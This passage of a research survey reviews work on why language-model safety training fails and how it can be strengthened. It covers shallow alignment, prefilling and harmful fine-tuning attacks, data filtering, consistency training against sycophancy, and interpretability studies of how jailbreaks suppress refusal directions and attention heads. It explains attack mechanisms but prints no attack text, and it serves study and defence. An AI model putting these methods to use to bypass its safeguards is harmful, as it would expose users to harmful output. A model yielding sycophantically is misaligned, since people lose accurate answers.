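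The two experiments are consistent if CLIP needs some sketches but not sketches of the same objects. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had left open whether a model trained on sketches of cats but only photographs of dogs would recognise a sketch of a dog. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports controlled experiments on this question, in which training on a wider variety of styles helped. But including a style didn't always help the model recognise new kinds of object in that style, so a list of the styles in the training data isn't enough to predict what a model will recognise.

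### Safety training that affects only the first words

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it writes one. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much safety training had changed these probabilities at each position in an answer. It compared the original and safety-trained versions of two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, both now old.

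The researchers paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers written by another model. At position $k$ of an answer $y$ to a request $x$, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two versions:

$$D_k=\sum_v \pi_{\text{safe}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{safe}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

The sum runs over every possible next token $v$, and $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before position $k$. The result is zero if both versions assign the same probabilities. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, so safety training had changed how the models began an answer far more than how they continued one that was already harmful. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

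A model can look safe after such a change because a response that begins as a refusal tends to continue as one. The original Llama-2-7B, without safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers began its responses with the first words of a refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. For Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%.

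In the reverse test, the safety-trained Llama-2 gave no harmful answers to the plain requests. When it was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and with 40 tokens, in 57.0%. The opening words therefore come close to meeting both of Hesslow's conditions, because adding a refusal's opening made an untrained model mostly safe and taking it away from a trained one often made it fail. But the trained model still avoided harm in over 40% of cases even with 40 tokens, so its safety didn't depend entirely on the opening.

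#### Why the training stays shallow

Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary safety training gives a model little reason to learn more than how to open with a refusal. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. When developers reward a model for its own answers, a model that always opens with a refusal gets no practice at recovering from a harmful opening.

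*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds an explanation based on how models learn. Training changes the weights more when the model gives the correct next token a low probability. A model without safety training gives the first word of a refusal a low probability, but after a few words the rest is fairly predictable, so most of the learning happens at the start.

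They prove a version of this. If the model gives the correct next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$ late in an answer, the gradient of its next-token probabilities there is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ limits how strongly the weights affect the scores behind those probabilities. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the limit is about $0.14C$. But in the two Llama models the researchers measured, the average probability of the next token rose to only around 0.5. With $\epsilon=0.5$, the limit is $C$, which holds for any model, so the proof adds little for tokens at that level. The researchers present the measurement as support for a softer version of their assumption. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also argues that the learning signal is concentrated on early tokens, but attributes this partly to the longer chains of computation behind later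 ones.

#### Training a model to recover

If shallow training causes the weakness, deeper training should reduce it. Qi and colleagues gave the safety-trained Llama-2 further training on 256 harmful requests. In half of the training samples, the answer opened with 1 to 100 tokens of harmful text and then switched to a refusal. To keep the model useful, they also included harmless requests paired with its original answers.

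The new model continued to differ from the original Llama much further into an answer than the old model did. It was also safer under several kinds of attack.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer already in place | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens already in place | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Machine-optimised text added to the request, first test set | 36.5% | 18.4% |
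| Machine-optimised text added to the request, second test set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Altered sampling settings, first test set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Altered sampling settings, second test set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

General helpfulness fell slightly, with the share of answers preferred to a reference model's dropping from 51.8% to 49.5% in one test. The training resembled the first two attacks, so improvement there is the least surprising. The last four results suggest that deeper training also helps against other forms of attack, though machine-optimised text still worked fairly often. The comparison model had no extra safety training, so some of the improvement could come from practising refusals in general rather than from practising them late in an answer.

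#### Depth since 2024

Later methods have produced deeper changes without using the same kind of example. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a standard method, which trains a model to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones, with a staged version. Training in stages raised the paper's measure of how strongly a model suppresses unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens from 3.3 to 9.0, averaged over three models. The staged models also did better when an answer had already begun harmfully.

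*SAVeR²* (2026) applies the measurement to models that reason before they answer. Its safety training produced a high KL divergence throughout answers to harmful requests and a low one on general tasks. This pattern is promising, but KL divergence measures only how much training changed the model's probabilities, so researchers also need to attack the model to test whether its answers became safer.

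*ShallowDefend* (2026) instead makes the model decide later, by training it to assess the conversation before committing to an answer. Safety then no longer depends on the first few words, because the effect of safety training is spread over the assessment and peaks near the decision. After the decision, the effect fades and the trained and untrained versions become alike again, so the method may offer little protection if something goes wrong later in the answer.

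Lyu and colleagues argue that this possibility matters because a model tends to continue whatever it began most recently, even if it started by refusing. They propose training the model to recover from harmful text at any point, since training it to refuse for longer at the start wouldn't solve the problem. They report that a simple version of this training improved robustness.

A model may continue a harmful answer even though its activations already contain some of the information it needs to recover. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a model's activations distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answer gets longer. Researchers can detect this difference well if they insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and read the activations there, but much less well from the activations at the answer's own tokens.

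#### Protecting the opening during fine-tuning

Shallow training would also explain why further training removes safety so easily. Qi and colleagues trained the safe Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples. After six weight updates, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. The largest changes were in the first few tokens of its answers.

To test whether those tokens were responsible, the researchers limited how far training could change them. Let $\Delta_t$ be the logarithm of the probability that the original safe model gave token $t$, divided by the probability that the model now gives it. The researchers multiplied the training signal for that token by

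$$w_t=\frac{2}{1+e^{-\beta_t\Delta_t}}$$

At first the two probabilities are equal, so $\Delta_t=0$ and $w_t=1$, as in ordinary training. As training makes the token more likely, $w_t$ shrinks, and a larger $\beta_t$ makes it shrink faster. The researchers used $\beta_t=0.5$ for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token's probability has tripled, the signal falls to 20% of its original strength if $\beta_t=2$, but only to about 95% if $\beta_t=0.1$.

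After training on the harmful examples, the constrained Llama-2 gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% without the constraint. For Gemma, the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%. The constraint also helped when the data were harmless: ordinary training on conversation summaries raised Llama-2's rate from 1.5% to 23.4%, while constrained training raised it to 3.2%. The models learned most of the harmless tasks about as well as before, although Llama-2's accuracy on maths problems was 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

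A company that lets customers fine-tune its models could impose this constraint. It would be no use for a model that anyone can download, because an attacker would fine-tune without it.

### Leaving knowledge out of pretraining

Developers of downloadable models need a safeguard that survives any changes other people make to the weights. Most safeguards come from post-training, and they may hide a capability without removing it. One response is to intervene earlier, as *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) does by adding reflections on safety to the pretraining text. The paper describes deep alignment as an open challenge.

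O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to prevent models from learning dangerous knowledge during training. They trained several language models from scratch, all with the same architecture and 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text each. One learned from ordinary data, and the others from data without documents about biological topics that could help someone cause harm. To reach the same total, the models trained on filtered data saw a little of it more than once.

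The strong filter removed every pretraining document that contained at least two terms from a list, or about 8% of them. A weaker version sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. The filters took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

The researchers measured knowledge with biology questions that are related to dangerous work but harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, where random guessing would score 25%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a test in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the added test, and about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge.

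#### Filtering and circuit breaking

For comparison, the researchers gave the unfiltered model a safeguard called circuit breaking, a form of post-training that changes the model's activations on dangerous material so that they no longer resemble the originals. Filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well when the models weren't under attack, but they failed in different circumstances.

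| Test | Filtered data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the missing biology | Resisted for up to 10,000 updates | Failed much sooner |
| Further training on unrelated text | Unaffected | Quickly failed |
| A passage with the answer in the prompt | Failed | Resisted |
| Further training plus such a passage | Failed | Failed |

A model trained on filtered data has to learn the missing knowledge, while the unfiltered model with circuit breaking may only have to recover it. This would explain why even unrelated training undid circuit breaking. But filtering may achieve little if an assistant can search the web, because it can read the facts it lacks. Anyone who can find the information through the assistant could probably find it without one, though.

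Combining the two safeguards gave better protection against several attacks, but not against an attack that combined further training with a passage containing the answer. Adding false biological information to the training data often increased the filtered models' scores, although the researchers had expected it to add protection. This may be because text that merely sounded like biology taught the models to guess better on the tests.

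O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 updates is not many in absolute terms. Someone who can run a hundred can probably run more. The researchers think good training data would be harder to obtain than computing power, and note that the harmless dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make. The models were also small and had not been trained as assistants, and the tests covered only factual knowledge. Larger models might work out missing facts from what remains, which the experiment didn't test.

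#### Knowledge and tendencies

Filtering has been less successful against bad behaviour in general. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which researchers removed toxic or otherwise harmful text before training. After safety training, models trained on the filtered data were sometimes less robust to certain attacks than models trained on the unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from one of these studies and found that filtering didn't consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning.

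The researchers suggest that the difference depends on what the filter is meant to remove. A technical fact is precise and appears in few documents, so a model that never sees those documents is unlikely to produce it. Tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests need no precise knowledge, and a model can pick them up from many sources. The model may even need examples of harmful behaviour to learn what to avoid. They offer this explanation as speculation. A direct test would apply the same filter design to a fact and a tendency in the same model.

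### Larger models and longer reasoning

Size is harder to isolate than data, because developers often change other things when they train a larger model. Results from single model families suggest that size helps with some kinds of stress up to a point. *FLUKE* (2025) compares three sizes of Llama 3.1 on school maths problems with altered wording. Its score for lack of robustness fell sharply from the smallest model to the middle one.

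| Alteration | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Capitalisation | 11 | 2 | 5 |
| Active or passive voice | 11 | 2 | 6 |
| Negation | 22 | 17 | 18 |
| Average of all 11 alterations | 10.4 | 3.8 | 5.4 |

*FLUKE* describes the gains beyond 70 billion parameters as diminishing, but in this table the largest model did worse than the middle one on seven of the 11 alterations. The differences are small, and some may be noise. Negation remained difficult for models of every size.

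Robustness can also improve when accuracy doesn't. A model normally splits text into tokens in one standard way, but other splits are possible. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) tests models on random splits. On maths problems in several languages, models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters all had 44–45% accuracy with standard splits. With random splits, the smallest lost 21.1% of its performance and the largest 16.2%. Most of the improvement again came from the first increase in size, from 4 to 8 billion parameters. This is some evidence against the view that robustness is simply a by-product of being good at the task.

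Size seems to help more with alterations like these, which involve no attacker, than with deliberate attacks. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), a study of how robustness changes with computing power, noted that the most advanced models were still not robust to adversarial attack. In Cisco's later comparison, the smaller versions of GPT-5.4 resisted persistent attackers better than the full model.

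#### Time to think

The amount of reasoning a model does before it answers is easier to vary, since researchers can change it without retraining the model. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied it in two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. With more reasoning, a variety of attacks succeeded less often, and in many cases the success rate approached zero, although the researchers had not trained the models against these attacks. In some important cases, more reasoning did not help.

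This is better evidence than the comparison of Grok's two modes, which may differ in training. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar benefit in smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, but only when their reasoning was hidden. When others could see the intermediate steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

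One possible reason is that small chances add up, as they do for an attacker who tries many phrasings. If each step of reasoning has an independent 1% chance of containing something harmful, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 steps does. The final answer may be safer after 100 steps, but someone who can read the steps has more chances to find harmful content that the answer leaves out. Whether longer reasoning makes a system more robust therefore depends partly on how much of the reasoning users can see.

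*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that the exceptions arise because extra reasoning helps more when the components of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. The model can then recognise those components and apply its instructions to them. If it can't, extra reasoning helps little. In the experiments, extra reasoning added more robustness to models that were already fairly robust, and differences in model size didn't explain this pattern. Light training on attacked inputs should therefore make later reasoning more effective.

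This resembles the result for CLIP, although that result concerns recognition rather than reasoning. In both cases, a model handled difficult inputs better when its training had included similar ones. If more reasoning time makes a model more robust to familiar attacks, it may not help as much against new ones.

### Training for consistent answers

Most of these changes target one weakness and tend to help less against others. For example, Qi and colleagues' recovery training made Llama-2 much safer when an answer had started out harmful, but the model remained vulnerable to further training on harmful data.

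Consistency training is one candidate. It starts from the observation that a model often behaves well until someone adds a detail that should make no difference. If a user mentions their opinion before asking a factual question, the model might agree with them, a failure under pressure called sycophancy. A jailbreak may similarly surround a harmful request with irrelevant material. In both cases, the model should respond as it would have without the addition.

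*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compares two ways of teaching this. In the first, the model answers the plain prompt and then learns to give the same answer to the altered one. If $x$ is the plain prompt, $x'$ the altered one and $y$ the model's answer to $x$, training minimises

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x')$$

The second method trains the model to have similar *activations* for the two prompts. Training on answers gave stronger protection against jailbreaks, though the researchers had expected training on activations to work better. The advantage of training on activations was that it barely changed how often the model refused harmless requests.

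The model supplies its own target answers, so developers don't need people or another model to write them. They can also generate new answers whenever the model changes, which avoids training a newer model to imitate an older one. But the model learns to repeat its answer to the plain prompt even if that answer is wrong. If it would help with a harmful request when asked directly, consistency training doesn't teach it to refuse.

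Developers also have to decide which details are irrelevant. The answer to a factual question shouldn't depend on the user's opinion, but medical advice should depend on their medical history. The choice is often clear for sycophancy and jailbreaks, but less so for an agent whose instructions conflict, because the conflict may be a good reason to act differently, such as by stopping to ask.

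## Inside language models when refusal fails

We can think of a refusal as three steps. The model detects that a request is harmful, decides to refuse, and writes the refusal. A jailbreak can break any of these steps, and the harmful answer may look the same whichever one failed. To find out which step failed, researchers compare a model's activations on requests it refuses with those on requests it answers, then change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

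### A direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful requests, $H$, and 128 harmless ones, $B$, and recorded its activations $x$ just before it answered. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the space of activations:

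$$r=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t\in H}x(t)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t\in B}x(t)$$

Averaging cancels most of what varies from one request to the next, such as the subject, and leaves a direction that consistently separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The researchers calculated a direction at every layer for each of the fixed marker tokens between the request and the answer, then kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests.

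Removing the direction means setting an activation's component along it to zero. If $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length one, the new activation is

$$x'=x-(\hat r^\top x)\,\hat r$$

For example, removing the direction $\hat r=(1,0)$ from $x=(3,4)$ leaves $(0,4)$. The models refused nearly all of 100 new harmful requests without intervention, but far fewer when the direction was removed at every layer and position. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse even harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction hardly affected most tests of general ability, though scores on a test of truthfulness fell.

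The direction therefore nearly meets both of Hesslow's conditions for a cause of refusal. But Arditi and colleagues selected it for these effects and describe their result as a proof that such a direction exists. They also concede that its meaning is unclear and that it might represent refusal, harm or danger.

One type of jailbreak adds machine-optimised text to a harmful request. In a test on the smallest Qwen model, this text lowered the activations along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random text of the same length did not. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the added text. The test covered only one model and one optimised text.

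### More than one direction

Later work found that more than one direction can control refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues, which found that these directions form cones. Each cone contains every combination of a few basic directions with no negative weights. Separate directions aren't necessarily separate mechanisms, because removing one may also disable another. To identify separate mechanisms, researchers have to account for such effects, including non-linear ones.

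*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusals of unclear requests or of tasks beyond the model's abilities. Steering with any of the directions produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. After ablation, however, several components of refusal remained. The paper attributes these results to a core of features that all refusals share, along with other features that affect the style of each kind. A single direction is therefore a useful summary, but a test that measures only that direction could miss part of what makes a model refuse.

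### Recognising harm without refusing

Chat models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a direction in their activations that separates the two kinds of request could represent either harm or refusal. To distinguish these possibilities, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful requests that three open models had answered and harmless requests that the models had refused.

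At the last token of the request, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, but at the last marker token before the answer, they grouped mainly by whether the model went on to refuse. Removing the markers lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2. This suggests that part of the decision to refuse forms at the markers, although removing them also makes the format unfamiliar, which might weaken refusal for other reasons.

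The researchers calculated a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In ordinary use, adding either direction can make a model refuse a harmless request. To separate their effects, they added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise.

For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not. The harmfulness direction produces a refusal in one task and an affirmative answer in the other, so it can't simply make negative words more likely. The refusal direction might, because subtracting it tended to produce "Certainly" even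 when the request was harmless.

#### Which step a jailbreak breaks

Zhao and colleagues then measured whether a model's activations still marked a request as harmful when the model answered it. Let $h_l$ be the activation at the end of the request in layer $l$, and let $\mu_l^{+}$ and $\mu_l^{-}$ be the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. The score over all $L$ layers is

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos(h_l,\mu_l^{+})-\cos(h_l,\mu_l^{-})\right]$$

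A positive score means the activations are more like those for harmful requests. The researchers call the score the model's "belief", but it only measures similarity. The table gives the share of harmful requests that had a positive score even though the model answered them.

| Type of request | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-optimised text added | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
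| Placed inside a prepared jailbreak text | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Reworded to persuade | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| No jailbreak | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |

Machine-optimised text rarely hid the harm from the model, so these jailbreaks must have worked at a later step. Arditi and colleagues had earlier found that such text suppresses the refusal direction, while Zou and colleagues had reported in 2023 that it hardly changes a model's representation of harm. These findings appear to conflict, but both can be right if the model represents harm and refusal separately.

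Persuasive rewording was more likely to keep the models from detecting harm, especially Llama-2. The prepared texts kept Qwen2 from detecting harm nearly half the time but never had this effect on the Llama models. These rates depend on setting the boundary at zero, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the best boundary may lie elsewhere.

Fine-tuning seems to affect a still later step. After the researchers trained models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests, the models began to comply with new harmful requests. Their harmfulness scores hardly changed, however, and the researchers report similar results for the refusal representation. The training may therefore have changed mainly how the models turn these signals into words. That would fit Qi and colleagues' finding that harmful fine-tuning changes the first few words of an answer most.

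### Heads that attacks suppress and heads that stay active

In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) looked for the attention heads responsible for successful jailbreaks. They ran about 10,000 attack attempts on each of two open models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They kept only matched pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the attacked version, leaving 378 pairs for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3.

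The refusal direction is clearest in the middle layers. The researchers traced it backwards through the weights of earlier heads to calculate how much each head's output contributes to it. They then compared the distributions of these contributions for harmless requests, refused harmful requests and successful attacks. For two distributions $p_1$ and $p_2$, the overlap is

$$\mathrm{OVL}=\int \min\big(p_1(z),p_2(z)\big)\,dz$$

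The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The researchers selected heads with an overlap below 0.5 between harmless and harmful requests. They classed a head as stable if its overlap between harmful requests and attacks was above 0.5. They divided the others into heads that contributed less to refusal under attack and heads that contributed more. The table also includes a smaller check on a 70-billion-parameter model.

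| | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 378 | 176 | 40 |
| Heads analysed | 480 | 416 | 1,728 |
| Stable heads | 43 | 80 | 200 |
| Heads that attacks suppress | 20 | 21 | 62 |
| Heads more active under attack | 19 | 17 | 83 |

In the two smaller models, most of the suppressed heads were in the first four layers, while most of the heads that became more active were in layers 5 to 12. The exact numbers depend on the cut-off. In Llama-3 8B, lowering it to 0.4 leaves 7 suppressed heads, and raising it to 0.6 gives 45.

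#### A sufficient route to failure

Yin and colleagues tested whether suppression causes failure by pushing the outputs of the suppressed heads away from refusal on plain harmful requests that the models refused. In Llama-3 8B, intervening on eight heads raised the rate of harmful answers from about 0% to 95.0%, and intervening on all 21 raised it to 99.5%. In Llama-2, the rates were 81.6% with eight heads and 83.7% with all 20. The same intervention on random heads produced rates of only 4.0% in Llama-3 and 10.2% in Llama-2.

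Yin and colleagues conclude that suppressing these early heads is enough to make refusal fail, but they do not claim this is the only cause.

The intervention may also be stronger than what happens in a real attack. Che and Li found with their feature for unfamiliar names that pushing activations hard can produce behaviour that the activations' natural values don't. A useful test would be to restore the suppressed heads to their normal values during a successful attack. If the model then refused, suppression would be necessary for that attack as well as sufficient for failure.

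#### What the active heads respond to

During successful attacks, activity along the refusal direction in the middle layers remained substantial, though on average it was 44% weaker than for plain harmful requests in Llama-2 and 28% weaker in Llama-3. Silencing the heads that become more active under attack reduced it by another 18% and 14%, respectively, so those heads help maintain the signal, but most of it comes from elsewhere.

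Yin and colleagues interpret the remaining activity as a sign that the models still represent the harm. They calculated how much each part of the input contributed to that activity. The words of the harmful request had similar effects on the suppressed heads and the more active ones. The text added by the attack lowered the suppressed heads' contributions by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised those of the more active heads by about as much.

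The more active heads may therefore respond to wording typical of attacks as well as to harm. Researchers could check this by putting harmless requests inside the same attack text. The heads whose contributions changed little under attack may be better evidence that a signal of harm survives.

### Continuing the text or refusing

*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied how the tendency to continue a text, learned in pretraining, conflicts with safety training in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The attacks it used made it look as if a compliant answer had already begun.

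The researchers first identified heads that affected the model's response to the attack, then silenced them one at a time. They called a head a safety head if silencing it made the attack succeed more often, and a continuation head if silencing it made the attack succeed less often. Amplifying the heads had the opposite effect. On one set of requests, the attack succeeded against Llama-2 58% of the time. Multiplying the output of three safety heads by five reduced this to 16%, while doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 92%.

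Deng and colleagues also used Zhao and colleagues' test, in which a model states whether a request could cause harm. They measured how often each model recognised harmful requests as its safety heads became weaker or stronger.

| Model | Safety heads silenced | Unchanged | Amplified fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 51.5% | 89.0% | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 97.1% | 97.1% | 44.6% |

In Llama-2, the safety heads helped the model recognise harm. In Qwen2.5, recognition didn't depend on them, and amplifying them made the model answer "No" more often, even though "No" was the wrong answer in this test. Qwen2.5's safety heads therefore seem to produce refusals rather than judgements of harm.

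The researchers used the conflict between the two types of head to make the models safer. For each new token, they ran a model normally, with amplified safety heads and with amplified continuation heads. They combined the resulting scores for the possible next tokens as

$$z=z_{\text{normal}}+\alpha\,(z_{\text{safety}}-z_{\text{continuation}})$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. On the same requests, the attack success rate fell from 58% to 10% in Llama-2 and from 68% to 7% in Qwen2.5. With random heads, it fell only to 53% and 67%, so the improvement depended on the heads the researchers had identified. However, they limited answers to 32 tokens, and a model that starts with a refusal and then complies could pass such a short test.

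Deng and colleagues also examined Llama-2-7B-Chat, and found that the most influential attention heads were mainly in layers 15 to 17 and 25 to 27. Yin and colleagues found critical heads in earlier layers, but they looked only at layers 0 to 14, so they could not have found the later ones. The early and late heads may belong to successive steps of one process, or different attacks may break refusal in different places. Running both analyses on the same attacks would help decide between these explanations.

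### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

If jailbreaks work in different ways, an average over many may not describe any of them well. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) therefore looks for the few changes that would have made a model refuse one particular jailbreak.

Their method compares a successful jailbreak with the plain request that the model refused. Each change affects one token in the jailbreak, along one feature from a sparse autoencoder, and gives that feature the value it had in the plain request. Suppose $p_o$ and $p_j$ are the model's predictions for the first token of its answer to the plain request and to the jailbreak. The method estimates the effect of changing token $i$ along feature direction $v$ as

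$$d(i,v)=\left[\nabla_{h_{j,i}}\mathrm{KL}(p_o\,\|\,p_j)^\top v\right]\left[(h_{o,i}-h_{j,i})^\top v\right]$$

where $h_{j,i}$ is the token's activation in the jailbreak and $h_{o,i}$ is the activation of its counterpart in the plain request. The first bracket measures how quickly the two predictions diverge as the activation moves along $v$, and the second measures how far the change would move it. The method makes the change with the most negative estimate, recalculates, and repeats up to 20 times.

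In Llama 3.1 8B, six to eight changes in the early layers were enough on average to restore the first word of the refusal. Gemma 3 27B needed about nine, in layer 36 or later, and Qwen3 8B needed about ten in layer 22. Two earlier methods adapted for comparison often failed even after 20 changes. In Llama's early layers, the most useful changes were mostly to tokens in the request, while in the middle layers they were mostly to punctuation and the markers before the answer. This fits Zhao and colleagues' evidence that models encode harm first and the decision to refuse later.

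In one case, a role-play jailbreak got Llama to answer a request about obtaining illegal weapons. Two changes in a middle layer restored the refusal. One strengthened a feature that is usually active on harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature that is usually active on requests for computer code. The jailbreak had apparently made the request seem less harmful and more like a programming task.

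In an early layer, restoring the refusal took five changes, which were much harder to understand. One involved a feature associated with newsletters and website cookies. The last strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions, the opposite of what one would expect. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misinterpreted that feature. A set of changes can therefore cause refusal even when people can't understand why.

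These experiments come close to meeting Hesslow's second condition, because reversing the supposed cause makes the failure disappear. They also use values from a real request, so the changes may be less artificial than a strong push. But the method chooses the best next change at each step without checking whether a smaller set would work, so a "minimal" set is small but not necessarily the smallest possible. Matching tokens between the two requests at random worked about as well as matching them in order. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that most tokens in a refused request may carry a similar safety signal.

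Their main measure of success is based only on the first word of the answer. Some jailbreaks lead the model to begin with a refusal and then comply, so this measure can count a harmful answer as a refusal. In about 10% of the Llama pairs, the refusal and the harmful answer started with the same word. The researchers also judged complete answers to 50 jailbreaks of Llama, and their method still did better than the other two.

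### Failures within a model and differences between models

Most of these experiments compare a plain request with a successful attack on the same model. They help explain how refusal breaks down, but not why most attacks fail or why an attack that works on one model fails on another. Yin and colleagues left out failed attacks. If those attacks also suppress the early heads, suppression can't explain why some attacks succeed and others fail.

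Their results also suggest that a model's sensitivity to suppression doesn't determine how often real attacks succeed. About 3.8% of attempts on Llama-2 produced a successful pair, roughly twice the share for Llama-3 8B, yet suppressing the heads produced harmful answers less often in Llama-2. The larger Llama-3 was harder to attack, with a success rate below 0.5%. It needed about 40 suppressed heads to reach the level the smaller one reached with eight, but these are similar shares of the heads analysed, at 2.3% and 1.9%.

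The best evidence about how models differ comes from studies of what their components do. Safety heads support recognition in Llama-2 and refusal in Qwen2.5, so the same damage to these heads could affect the two models differently. Zhao and colleagues' scores also suggest that the same type of jailbreak can break different steps in different models.

After Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers 22.6% of the time with its default system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) and 79.9% of the time without it. The system prompt made little difference in Qwen 7B, which gave harmful answers 79.2% of the time with it and 74.8% without it. Llama-2's prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further analysis suggested that the wording alone didn't explain the gap between the models. Llama-2 may respond more strongly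 to such instructions, which would give it some protection even without the refusal direction.

None of these results shows that an internal difference made one model robust and another fail, because the models also differ in many other ways. A better test would use near-identical models, such as the 150 that Chang and colleagues trained. Researchers could choose a jailbreak that works on one model and fails on another, then copy the activations of the relevant heads from one model to the other on matching inputs. But models from different pretraining runs may represent harm in different directions, so researchers might have to translate the activations first.

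### Do the results apply to current models?

Some evidence suggests that the basic pattern isn't limited to one model or size. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in all 13 of their models, and Yin and colleagues found suppressed early heads and more active middle-layer heads in a 70-billion-parameter Llama. But the Llama finding is based on only 40 pairs, and the evidence that the model is sensitive to suppression comes from a test on 50 requests. The most detailed studies use models with seven or eight billion parameters, several of them from 2023 or 2024. Kumar and Ahuja's tests on Gemma 3 and Qwen3 are more recent, but these models are also open and much smaller than the leading ones.

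Current models may refuse differently, since many write out reasoning before they answer, and part of the decision may happen in that text rather than at the markers before the answer. These studies also focus on single prompts, while tests of released products found that a persistent attacker can get very different results. Developers could look for the same directions and heads in their closed models, but outsiders can't inspect the activations.

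Better protection also makes this kind of research harder, because it leaves fewer successful attacks to study. Researchers will need stronger attacks or, as Yin and colleagues suggest, experiments that don't depend on attacks succeeding.

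## Inside language models under pressure

Researchers study failures under pressure much as they study jailbreaks. They look for a direction along which a model's activations shift as the pressure builds, then steer the model along it to see whether its behaviour changes.

These results have at least three possible explanations. Training may give a model a fairly stable character that determines how it behaves under pressure. The model may instead be reacting to cues in the text, because repeated failure often leads to despair in the human writing it learned from. Or it may be responding to the artificial setting of a test. Much of this research uses the names of emotions, but only to refer to representations that affect a model's behaviour, which leaves open whether the model feels anything.

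### A user who doubts the science

A sycophantic model might abandon a scientific consensus when a user doubts it. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested this with three small open models on climate change, vaccines and evolution. The question stayed the same, but the user was neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. Cheon measured how often the answers used phrases that assert the consensus, and how often they presented it as one view among several.

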